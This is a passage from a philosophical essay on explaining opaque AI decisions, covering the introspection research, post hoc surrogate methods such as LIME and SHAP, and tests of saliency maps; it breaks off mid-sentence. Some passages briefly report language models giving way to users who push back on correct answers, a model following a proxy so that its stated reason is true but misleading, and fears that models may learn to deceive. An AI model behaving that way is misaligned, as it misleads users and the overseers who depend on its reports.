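To settle their disagreement, the doctors need the risk figure and a discussion of what matters, not an account of how the network works. But if the system printed only "give antibiotics", they couldn't tell what balance of harms the advice was based on. Durán and Jongsma want systems to rank several suitable treatments and give the risks of each, so that patients can choose by their own values. Similarly, a lender's test results can show how many borrowers will default, but not how many reliable applicants it is acceptable to turn away to avoid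 one default, or whether the lender may use addresses at all.

Some opponents of transparency would still require reasons. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that fairness, trust, contestability and planning are better served by "justifiability", an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. A lender couldn't meet this standard just by reporting that its network is right 95% of the time, because that wouldn't tell the applicant why refusing her was correct.

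### How well people know their own reasons

The other main argument against requiring explanations begins with psychology. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know what influenced them. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when the researchers asked for their reasons, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

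In another study, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when later asked to name a detergent. They said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand, their mothers used it, or they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that people who hadn't taken part in such experiments tended to guess the same reasons that participants gave. They inferred that participants were working out what would usually make someone choose a detergent, rather than observing their own minds.

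In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. In three of each participant's 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted people who later claimed to have suspected something.

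The others defended a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. On average, people described their reasons in as much detail and with as much confidence as when there was no trick. Johansson and his colleagues called this choice blindness.

The team later got similar results with jam and tea. At a supermarket, shoppers tasted two jams, picked one, and unknowingly tasted the other while they explained their preference. They noticed no more than a third of the switches. In a 2012 survey about moral questions, the researchers secretly reversed two of the statements people had rated, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of the reversals.

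Critics have narrowed Nisbett and Wilson's conclusions. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the effect of position on which stockings people chose appeared only when Nisbett and Wilson compared many people, so no individual could have discovered it by introspection. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that shoppers might have looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. In that case they were responding to the comparison, and were right to deny that they had chosen by position. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thinking more accurately when they speak aloud while solving a problem than when they are asked about it later.

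In 2013, the French researcher Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the photograph experiment and challenged its conclusion. For some choices, a trained interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. They detected 80% of the switches with this help, but missed most of them without it, as in the original experiment. People can apparently recall more about how they made a decision than they normally do.

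Choice blindness also doesn't show that people are wrong about the reasons for their real choices, since the participants were explaining choices they hadn't made. The effects are strongest when the options are nearly alike and little depends on the result. A loan officer who refuses everyone with an income below 30 almost certainly knows why. He is less likely to be right about his reasons when he says that an applicant "didn't seem reliable".

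Hiring decisions often rest on impressions of this kind. In *Confabulation*, Bortolotti imagines a panel member who recommends Tim over Arya and says that Tim is more confident and has more relevant experience. The two candidates are equal on both counts, and Arya's ethnicity and appearance have influenced the panel member without her knowledge. She isn't lying, but her respectable reasons make the bias harder to find. Bortolotti still sees some benefit in such explanations, because once the panel member has stated her reasons, her colleagues can check them against the two CVs and correct her.

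### The double standard dispute

John Zerilli and three colleagues drew the lesson for AI in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They think that people demand too much of machines because they overestimate how transparent other people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
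2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, the concern is mistaken.

Zerilli and his colleagues still want machines to give the kind of explanation that people give, which cites beliefs and aims and leaves out the machinery underneath. Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. A loan officer can explain a refusal by saying he thought the applicant couldn't afford the repayments, and nobody expects him to describe what his neurons did. By the same standard, a lender that uses a neural network could tell the applicant which factors counted against her and leave out the network's weights.

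Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found in three experiments that people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), Bonezzi's team thinks that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. People may therefore have an illusion of explanatory depth about human decision-makers such as judges, as they do about zips and helicopters.

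But we could also remove a double standard by asking more of people. The psychological evidence might convince us that loan officers should have to follow written criteria, or that judges' reasons need closer review. And the law doesn't always treat machines more strictly than people, as Regulation B shows.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard for machines and people in 2021. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018 and killed 189 people. Software on the aircraft pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply. Someone who wants to prevent another crash needs to know instead that the designers let the system depend so heavily on one sensor. People can inspect and change a design far more easily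 than a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for what their machines do and should normally expect more transparency from machines than from each other.

Their example is a good reason to give investigators access to a system's design, but a weaker reason to explain every output to the people affected, since the passengers would have gained nothing from an explanation of the software's decision. The aircraft's software was also a conventional program that engineers could read.

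Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is about neural networks. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅,

where the xs are the colours of individual pixels. No ordinary belief corresponds to this quantity. If the decisive features of a network are like that, nobody can truthfully explain its output in the way that Zerilli and his colleagues recommend. They would have to settle for an account of its design or do without an explanation.

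Hill accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines are as transparent as people, and attacks the second step. He thinks human opacity is tolerable because the hidden processes are similar from person to person, change slowly and are fairly safe. Machines vary much more and change quickly. His extreme example is an AI system that turns the universe into paper clips, which some theorists fear and no human decision-maker would choose to do. A more ordinary worry is discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an opaque system may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

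Hill's reply is persuasive about systems that are unfamiliar, though calling human opacity "safe" is generous. It also supports a different remedy from the one Zerilli and his colleagues discuss. If the danger lies in strange hidden processes, plausible reasons of the human kind won't reveal it and, as Hill points out, may even disguise it. His argument therefore supports looking inside systems, or keeping them away from important decisions, more than it supports giving applicants better explanations.

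### Reasons that shape later conduct

Peters, who defends scientists' trust in opaque models, identified a different contrast between people and machines in 2022. Someone who states a reason reports on her mind, but she also makes the kind of commitment that Mercier and Sperber described, and other people will criticise her if she doesn't keep it. Philosophers call this mindshaping. She may then bring her conduct into line with the reason, even if it was a rationalisation when she gave it, making it a better guide to what she will do.

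Peters finds support in the choice-blindness research. When Johansson's participants later chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had mistakenly defended. In an experiment by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people rated political statements and then received false feedback about their ratings. Many accepted the false rating as theirs. A week later, their attitudes were still shifted towards the false rating, especially if they had given reasons for it.

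The loan officer who dislikes people from P, but writes that the repayments would take up too much of the applicant's income, shows how this could work. If he sticks to that reason, he will also have to refuse her colleague across the river, who earns the same salary. People could then correctly predict his decisions from his note, but the reason in it still wouldn't be why he refused her. Mindshaping makes people more predictable afterwards, but Peters accepts that it can't change what caused a past decision. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what caused it.

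Peters also notes that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, and infers that they usually live up to their stated reasons. This is weak evidence, because applicants who each see only one letter can't tell whether the officer is consistent.

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found in 2005 that people can be flexible about their reasons. Participants chose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief, one with street experience and the other with a better education. They rated each qualification as more important when the man had it. But participants who had to commit to criteria before they learned which candidate was which did not favour the man. Stating reasons before a decision seems to restrain people better than looking for them afterwards.

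### Do language models keep to their reasons?

Peters was considering systems in which one program makes decisions and another explains them. The explainer doesn't influence the decisions. If it attributes a prisoner's high risk score to age when the cause was ethnicity, it will keep making that mistake until a programmer corrects it. Letting the explainer control the decisions would usually defeat the purpose of using the complex program, which developers expect to be more accurate than anything simple enough to explain it.

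A language model that makes a decision and then explains it doesn't fit this description, because the same network does both. It computes each new word from the text so far, including any reason it has already written. Suppose the lender's model writes that it refused the applicant because of her income, then assesses her neighbour in the same conversation. The stated reason is now part of the model's input and can affect the second decision. The feedback that Peters thought was missing can therefore occur, at least in this setting.

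Any effect that giving a reason has on a model's later decisions normally ends with the conversation. A lender would probably start a new conversation for each applicant, and writing a reason doesn't alter the model's weights. A loan officer remembers the reasons he gave earlier applicants, but the model has no record of its own unless somebody provides one. The lender could save the model's reasons and add them to the instructions for later cases, but the lender's staff would then choose which reasons the model must follow and could delete an inconvenient one.

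Language models also respond to criticism differently from a person who keeps to her reasons. She has to change her conduct when someone shows that she has been inconsistent, but stand by a good reason when someone merely complains. Language models tend to give way to users who push back, even when the first answer was right. An applicant who objected to a model's reason might get another, while the next applicant would get the original.

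Anthropic and OpenAI both use written principles in training their models: Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has a Model Spec. This is closer to Uhlmann and Cohen's criteria than to mindshaping, because the principles come before the decisions and people other than the decider wrote them. It also partly answers another of Peters's points, that an expert's intuitions often began as conscious reasoning that her profession had examined, whereas a network's habits come only from patterns in data. But a written principle doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. A model trained never to use an applicant's address might start using her bank branch, which can also indicate where she lives. Its statement that it ignores addresses would then be true but misleading.

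Researchers could test for mindshaping in language models by adapting the choice-blindness experiments. They would ask a model to choose between pairs of loan applicants, alter the record to show the opposite choice, and ask for a reason. They would then present new pairs in which the stated reason favoured one applicant and the model's original pattern of choices favoured the other. These pairs would appear in the same conversation, in a new one, or in a new one with the stated reasons saved in the instructions. In comparison trials, the model would see the altered record but not be asked for a reason. If stating a reason changed later choices only within the same conversation, Peters's contrast would still hold for a lender that starts a new conversation for each applicant.

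## The objection that post hoc explanations are rationalisations

Some critics think post hoc explanations of opaque systems are rationalisations, like the loan officer's note about repayments, because they need not describe how the system reached its output. If the critics are right, people who need explanations should choose systems whose workings they can read directly.

### Why critics distrust surrogate models

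Rudin (2018) stated the objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*: "Explanations must be wrong." The claim concerns surrogate models, which approximate an opaque system. If a surrogate matched the system completely, a lender could discard the system and decide loans with the surrogate. Otherwise, the surrogate will mislead people about some cases.

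Rudin adds that a surrogate that agrees with the system 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Since nobody knows which explanations are wrong, she concludes that people can't trust the explanations, or therefore the system. This goes too far, because explanations that are usually right can still be useful, and tests can show that a system is accurate without any explanation. But the 90% figure may also overstate how well the surrogate explains the system, because the surrogate could give the same answer for a different reason.

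Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores and found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, so it alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS seems to use its inputs in a way that a linear formula can't capture. COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. A surrogate could then predict the scores well by using a variable that COMPAS doesn't use. She would call such results "trends" or "summaries of predictions", because a judge who heard them called explanations would misunderstand the tool.

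An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows two almost identical heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute. Someone who saw only the husky map might think the network had recognised the dog's features, although the map shows only which parts of the picture influenced the result.

In 2021, Babic, Gerke and colleagues applied the objection to medicine. They warned that post hoc methods offer reasons that are "not necessarily the actual reasons" for a prediction, and leave doctors with "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the system. A doctor can't be sure in advance that the explanation for her next patient will make sense, whereas an interpretable model applies the same readable function to everyone. Changing a few pixels in a scan may also produce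 a very different explanation.

The philosopher Will Fleisher, who rejects the objection, reconstructed it in 2022 as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A post hoc explanation consists of a model that doesn't compute the same function as the original system.
2. This model is imperfectly faithful to the original system.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
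4. Therefore, post hoc explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

This conclusion is milder than the charge of ersatz understanding, since an explanation could teach people very little without giving them a false impression. Fleisher chose it because it is easier to defend and, if true, would still make the methods useless for their purpose. He accepts that surrogates work differently from the systems they imitate and match them imperfectly, but he denies that this makes them likely to teach people little.

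### Using interpretable models instead

Rudin wants people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, parole and medical treatment. She calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate. She says that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful entries such as age or number of past offences. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests just as accurately.

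Simple models also tend to need fewer inputs, which leaves fewer chances for typing errors. If people mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error, since 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73. It is also easier to see what a simple model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to take into account separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, but they could see it at once if the model were a list of three rules.

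Rudin also argues that readable models can lead to better predictions. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using cable records that went back to the 1890s. On the same version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers improved the predictions much more by reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them.

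Rudin's examples support a narrower claim than her title suggests. Courts and electricity companies have tables of meaningful entries, as did the hospitals in the pneumonia study, where a readable model also did well. She accepts that deep learning is much better at recognising images, and says only that researchers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She had never come across a high-stakes problem that required a completely opaque model, but that is one researcher's experience. Her claim is strongest for the kind of data lenders have, so a lender that wants to use a neural network should first compare it with a good simple model.

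Babic and colleagues share her distrust of post hoc explanations but would not require interpretable models throughout healthcare, because that would mean giving up deep learning, including a network that detects more than 15 kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. For such tools they would rely on clinical trials and do without explanations. When fairness is at stake, as when a hospital decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines, they would require interpretable models even if those were less accurate.

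They also suggest letting people change a system's inputs to see what it would then predict. Post hoc methods such as LIME do this automatically, thousands of times. If a doctor can learn something by making such changes herself, the objection must be to what a method does with the resulting predictions, not to querying the system from outside.

### How LIME builds a surrogate

LIME, the method from the husky study, explains a single output in five steps:

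1. It describes the case by features that a person can follow, each either present or absent. For a text these are usually words, and for a picture they are patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many altered copies of the case by switching some features off, for example by greying out patches.
3. It runs the opaque system on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
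5. It fits a linear formula with a small number of features to the recorded outputs. The coefficients in this formula are the explanation.

The fitted formula g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²,

where f(z) is the system's output for copy z. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weights fall as copies become less similar.

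Suppose the lender uses LIME to explain why its system denied the applicant. Let z₁ be 1 if her income stays at 40 and 0 if it rises to 55, and let z₂ be 1 if her address stays in P and 0 if it changes. These two variables give four versions of her file, including the original. A denial counts as 1 and an approval as 0.

| Income | Address | z₁ | z₂ | System's output | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
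| 40 | P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 40 | elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 55 | P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 55 | elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

If all four copies have the same weight, the best linear formula is

denial = −0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂.

The coefficient for income is 0.5 because the system denies half of the copies with an income of 40 and none of those with an income of 55. The coefficient for the address is 0.5 for the same reason. The constant, −0.25, makes the average score equal the share of copies denied, one in four.

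If a score above 0.5 counts as a denial, the surrogate gets all four cases right. But the lender would probably report the coefficients, which are 0.5 for income and 0.5 for address. Either a higher income or an address outside P would have got the applicant the loan, but she might take the coefficients to mean that a pay rise would get her only halfway there. The system refused her because she had a low income *and* lived in P, and a formula that adds separate contributions doesn't show that the refusal depended on both.

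The surrogate also fails for people who are less like her. It has only two settings for income, so an income of 25 has to count as "not raised". For someone outside P with an income of 25, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, which gives a score of 0.25, so the surrogate predicts approval, but the system denies this person. LIME could not detect the cut-off at 30 because none of the four copies had an income below 40.

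The coefficients of 0.5 also depend on how the method weights the copies. If each change to the file halves a copy's weight, the four weights are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and both coefficients rise to about 0.67. Both coefficients approach 1 as the altered copies' weights shrink further. The contributions in the applicant's letter could therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to almost 1, even though the system and her file stay the same.

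When there are too many features to try every combination, LIME uses a random sample of copies, so chance also affects the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, describes the method as fairly robust to this noise because it weights the copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Much of the trouble in the loan example comes from describing income as "raised" or "not raised". If the surrogate could use income as a number, a single linear condition would reproduce the lender's rule exactly:

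deny if income < 30 + 20z₂.

This surrogate predicts every decision correctly because it is the lender's rule in another form, as Rudin would expect. If the system were an opaque network that behaved this way, the lender could replace it with the formula.

*Why Should I Trust You?* acknowledges that some descriptions can't capture what a system does. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of important patches will explain why. There may also be no faithful linear explanation if the system is very non-linear even near the case being explained. The paper suggests estimating how well the surrogate matches the system on the altered copies and showing users the result. This would help users spot a bad fit, but the loan surrogate would score perfectly on matching decisions, and the applicant could still misread the two halves.

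### Surrogates as idealised models

Fleisher's reply to the rationalisation objection is that scientists learn from models with the same two defects. An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood in a model that helps people understand what it represents. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the amount of it, n, with the help of a constant, R. The model behind the law treats molecules as if they didn't attract one another and took up almost no space. More accurate equations exist, but the simple law gives nearly correct results under ordinary conditions, and shows that attraction between molecules hardly matters there. It misrepresents how gases work and is imperfectly accurate, yet a student who learns it understands gases better than before.

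Some idealisations distort things that do matter. Vampire bats need to feed every night, and bats that have found food share blood with others that haven't. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists use a model in which two bats repeatedly choose whether to share. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real populations are finite, and chance affects which bats survive and what their offspring inherit, but leaving chance out makes it easier to see how sharing benefits bats in the long run.

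Fleisher thinks LIME idealises in similar ways. A short linear formula is simple enough for people to use. Greying out parts of a picture shows them which parts made no important difference. Focusing on cases close to the original draws attention to small changes, the kind a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make.

He accepts that a model can be simple and also badly wrong, so these features are evidence of idealisation only if the model also makes good predictions. He also considers the worry that nobody can tell a surrogate's account from a just-so story, since nobody fully understands the original system. He replies that scientists don't fully understand climate change or subatomic particles either, and judge their models by how well they predict and explain.

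Fleisher's examples show that a model with both defects can provide understanding, but they don't refute the premise that such explanations *probably* provide little, because a few successful models from physics and biology don't show that most surrogates are like them. He admits that many uses of these methods may currently lack good support, partly because different methods often disagree about which features matter. *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, the Central New York Humanities Corridor's announcement of a later talk, claims that treating the methods as idealised models can also partly relieve this problem.

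The users also differ in what they know. Physicists know that the gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure, but an applicant who receives two coefficients doesn't know that they are unreliable for incomes below 30. An engineer could find this out by running the system on more files, which is much easier than experimenting on bats. Fleisher's comparison is therefore more convincing for an engineer with access to the system than for an applicant with a letter.

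### Telling idealisation from deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what distinguishes a good idealisation from a deceptive one. Her example of a deceptive one is the Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farmers, and the assumption was later dropped. The ideal gas law is also false but is a good idealisation, so the Dutch model's flaw can't be falsehood alone.

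SIDEs stands for "Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'". People using the framework ask what an explanation is for, what kind of idealisation it uses, which standards govern that kind, how to test whether the explanation meets them, and whether users will understand its limits. An explanation succeeds only if the answers are satisfactory and fit together.

Sullivan assumes, as a working hypothesis, that explanation methods aim at what the philosopher Michael Strevens calls minimalist idealisation. A minimalist model picks out the few factors that made the difference and distorts only those that didn't. Sullivan suggests several ways to test for this. Let b(x) be the opaque system's decision in case x, and e(x) the explanation model's. The mapping test requires that

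b(x) = e(x) for every x.

The elimination test concerns the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If X is the full set of features in a case and Y is any set of supposedly irrelevant ones, then removing Y should leave the decision unchanged:

b(X − Y) = b(X).

A weaker version of either test requires only that an explanation pass with a probability above some threshold. This might be enough for an engineer looking for faults, but Sullivan points out that a person affected by a decision may want the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

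The table applies both tests to four accounts of the loan refusal. Here, "removing" a feature means changing it. The last column adds a check on the factors each account includes.

| Account | Does it match the system's decisions? | Are the factors it leaves out irrelevant? | Do the factors it includes matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system refuses everyone earning under 50 | No: it approved her colleague across the river | No: her address matters | Yes |
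| The system refuses everyone earning under 30, and customers of one bank branch earning under 50 | Yes, for all present applicants | No: her address matters | Income does, but the branch doesn't |
| LIME's surrogate | Yes in the four nearby cases, but not for someone on 25 outside P | Yes | Yes |
| The lender's rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The account that cites the bank branch predicts better than LIME's surrogate but is a worse explanation, because changing the branch in her file would not change the system's output. ProPublica's model may have had the same fault, if COMPAS doesn't use race. A good explanation therefore has to do more than match the system's outputs. LIME's surrogate identifies the right factors, but its coefficients obscure how those factors combine, and none of these tests detects that.

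Sullivan concludes that idealisation failure is common among the leading methods, including LIME and SHAP, a feature attribution method based on Shapley values. In published tests, surrogates fell short of the agreement that mapping requires, and researchers have built systems for which LIME and SHAP failed to show the most important feature. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, so she inferred that part of her conclusion from such weaknesses. Her conclusion also depends on her working hypothesis, since a method that fails as a minimalist idealisation might succeed as another kind.

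Counterfactual explanations can face the same objection even when they come from running the system itself, because someone still has to choose which of the many true counterfactuals to give. Sullivan argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. If the aim is to help the applicant change the result, the lender can leave out factors she can't change, as long as it makes clear that it is giving advice and not the main reasons for the decision. If she takes the advice as a full explanation, she could miss that her race or sex was decisive.

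Advice also has to work in the applicant's real circumstances. Suppose the lender uses a network whose inputs include income and time in the current job. The network might approve her application if her income were higher and everything else stayed the same. But if she changes jobs to earn more, her time in the job falls to zero, and the network might refuse her again. The counterfactual would then be true of the network but useless as advice, because it ignored how her income and time in the job are connected.

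Sullivan's main suggested improvement is to use several idealised models together. Chemists, for example, use two theories of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions, because each is useful for different things. An auditor might likewise combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals. In one study, attacks designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But somebody would have to weigh conflicting results, and several explanations at once can confuse people. Sullivan therefore thinks this approach may suit engineers better than applicants.

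### Explanations at the level of ordinary reasons

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends post hoc explanations by comparing them with the reasons people give. He argues that someone can often judge whether a decision was justified if its explanation has the form of ordinary reasons and lets them reliably predict what the system will do. He doesn't claim that post hoc explanations reveal how a system works.

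Zerilli relies on Dennett's intentional stance, as he does in the double standard dispute. He would describe a system that predicts reoffending as if it had beliefs, such as "offenders over 21 who commit very serious crimes are high-risk". He thinks this description helps people predict and assess what machines do, though he doesn't think machines literally have beliefs. If the system treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, that is all a prisoner would need to know to challenge its decision.

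Zerilli argues that an explanation of a system should be at least as good a guide to its decisions as officials' reasons are to theirs. He admits that nobody may be able to measure how good a guide officials' reasons are, but sees no reason to think that machines would do worse, partly because the systems he has in mind are too simple to have deceptive motives. This is reasonable for a network that scores loans or prisoners, but less reassuring for large language models, which might learn to deceive people, as Amodei fears.

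Zerilli's standard is hardest to defend when an explanation cites the wrong factor but predicts well. He considers a model that uses age and criminal history, and an explanation that cites race because race is correlated with both. He calls this explanation "in some measure misleading" but still valuable if it predicts the model's scores accurately, because it reveals a real pattern. Rudin would refuse to call it an explanation.

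Each is right about a different use. A campaigner who wants to know whether a tool gives Black defendants higher scores can learn this from the pattern. A defendant challenging his own score needs to know what produced it, since he might waste his appeal arguing about race when the problem was a mistake in his criminal record. Zerilli himself says that a justification should cite the factors actually at work, but he takes these to be the factors from which one could reliably predict the same result if events happened again. By that standard, the applicant's bank branch would count as a reason for her refusal.

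He also lists cases in which people need to know more about how a system works, such as when it relies on a correlation that makes no sense to anyone or when it has malfunctioned and someone has to repair it.

Other defences rest on what people use explanations for. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations can improve doctors' functional understanding of a system, make doctors and the system more accurate together, or help doctors justify their decisions, even if the explanations don't reproduce the system's exact reasoning. Whether they have these effects is an empirical question. If they do, a lack of perfect faithfulness is no reason to stop using them for those purposes.

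*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) considers only scientific uses and argues for "bounded factivity", which means accepting explanations that are true within stated limits. In one study, researchers trained networks to identify type 2 diabetes from images of pancreatic tissue. The best network relied more on nerve structures and two less studied types of cell than on the beta cells that usually get most attention. The explanations also led the researchers to suspect that fat cells lie closer to the hormone-producing parts of the pancreas in people with diabetes. They measured the distances and confirmed this after allowing for age, sex and body mass index. A later test can confirm such a finding even if the explanation of the network was only roughly right.

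Oh also answers Rudin by pointing out that interpretable models are simplifications too. Scientists accept a readable model that only approximates the world, so Oh argues that they should also accept a readable surrogate that only approximates a network. The parallel works when scientists want to understand the world, but the refused applicant wants to understand the lender's decision. An interpretable model may predict repayment poorly and still explain exactly why the lender refused her, whereas a surrogate could also be wrong about the reason for the refusal.

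Oh concedes that the argument relies mainly on one study and gives no way to measure whether an explanation's limits are strict enough.

### What a surrogate has to get right

LIME's explanation of the loan refusal isn't a rationalisation, because it names income and address, and both affected the decision. The objection therefore doesn't hold for every imperfect surrogate, though it does hold for the explanation that cites the bank branch, however well that explanation predicts.

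To count as an idealisation, a surrogate should distort only what makes no difference to the user's question. The system must respond to the factors the surrogate includes, and changing the factors it leaves out must not alter the result within the range of cases it is meant to cover. If the user needs to know how the factors combine, the surrogate should preserve that too. The applicant needs to know this because she has to decide whether to raise her income, move or do both. For her, "Either an income of 55 or an address outside P would have been enough" is better than two coefficients of 0.5. It is just as simple, and the lender can get it from the same four runs of the system.

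The user also has to know where the simplification stops working. An engineer who knows that the loan surrogate covers only incomes from 40 to 55 can use it within that range, as physicists use the gas law where it holds. If the lender sends the same surrogate to an applicant with an income of 25 without stating that limit, it will mislead the applicant. Unlike physicists, a lender may also benefit from hiding where its simplification fails. It may prefer explanations that leave out the postcode, for example, so an auditor should be able to check them against the system itself.

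## Do machine explanations match what the system did?

An auditor can check an explanation of the lender's small system by running a few altered files. Systems with thousands of inputs are harder to check, so researchers have looked for general tests of which explanation methods are reliable. They first tested feature attribution and later language models, which can generate explanations of their own outputs in ordinary sentences.

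### Heat maps that hardly depended on the network

A network's weights contain what it has learned, so an explanation of the network should change if someone scrambles the weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test methods that produce heat maps. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, working backwards from the output. After each step, they made a new heat map for the same picture and compared it with the original heat map.

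The simple gradient and GradCAM methods passed. The simple gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM uses gradients from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. A developer therefore couldn't use them to find a fault in what the network had learned.

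In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned what the digit looked like.

The failed maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in any picture. Someone who sees the outline of a bird may assume that the network recognised the bird, but the outline comes from the picture. Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Its maps still showed the bird after several layers were randomised, but they soon bore no relation to the original map in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against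 it. A viewer could easily have missed this.

The test can rule out a method, but a method that passes may still highlight something the network ignores, as attribution methods did with the hospital tags. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer kind of image network and found that the maps changed a great deal when the weights were random.

### Methods that disagree

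In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Almost all routinely applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

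To find out how common this was, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures was the share of the k most important features that two explanations have in common,

|A ∩ B| / k,

where A and B are the two lists. Stricter measures also required the features to be in the same order or to count in the same direction. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which patches of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When two gradient methods scored the individual pixels of photographs, their correlation was 0.001.

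In a separate online study, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. SHAP, for example, needs a baseline of one or more comparison cases, whose details it replaces with the applicant's. The table shows the scores for her refusal with three different comparison cases.

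| Comparison case | Score for income | Score for address |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in P who earns 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Someone elsewhere who earns 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Someone elsewhere who earns 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A gradient would give her income a score of 0, because a tiny rise from 40 changes nothing. All these scores are correct. The first two answer Lipton's contrastive questions about her neighbour and her colleague, while the gradient answers a question about tiny changes that she would have no reason to ask. Disagreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any one of them is unfaithful, but it shows that a reader can't interpret a score without knowing what the method compared.

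*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, which would spare practitioners from choosing between conflicting explanations. But as Krishna and colleagues note, people can manipulate explanations to make an unfair system look fair. Agreement is therefore weak evidence when the company being checked has chosen the methods.

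### What attribution scores can't tell people

Someone who receives an attribution score will often want to know what would happen if she changed something. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that scores from some of the most popular methods can't reliably answer this. Their theorem covers any method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores φ for the different features add up to the difference between this output and the average output for the baseline,

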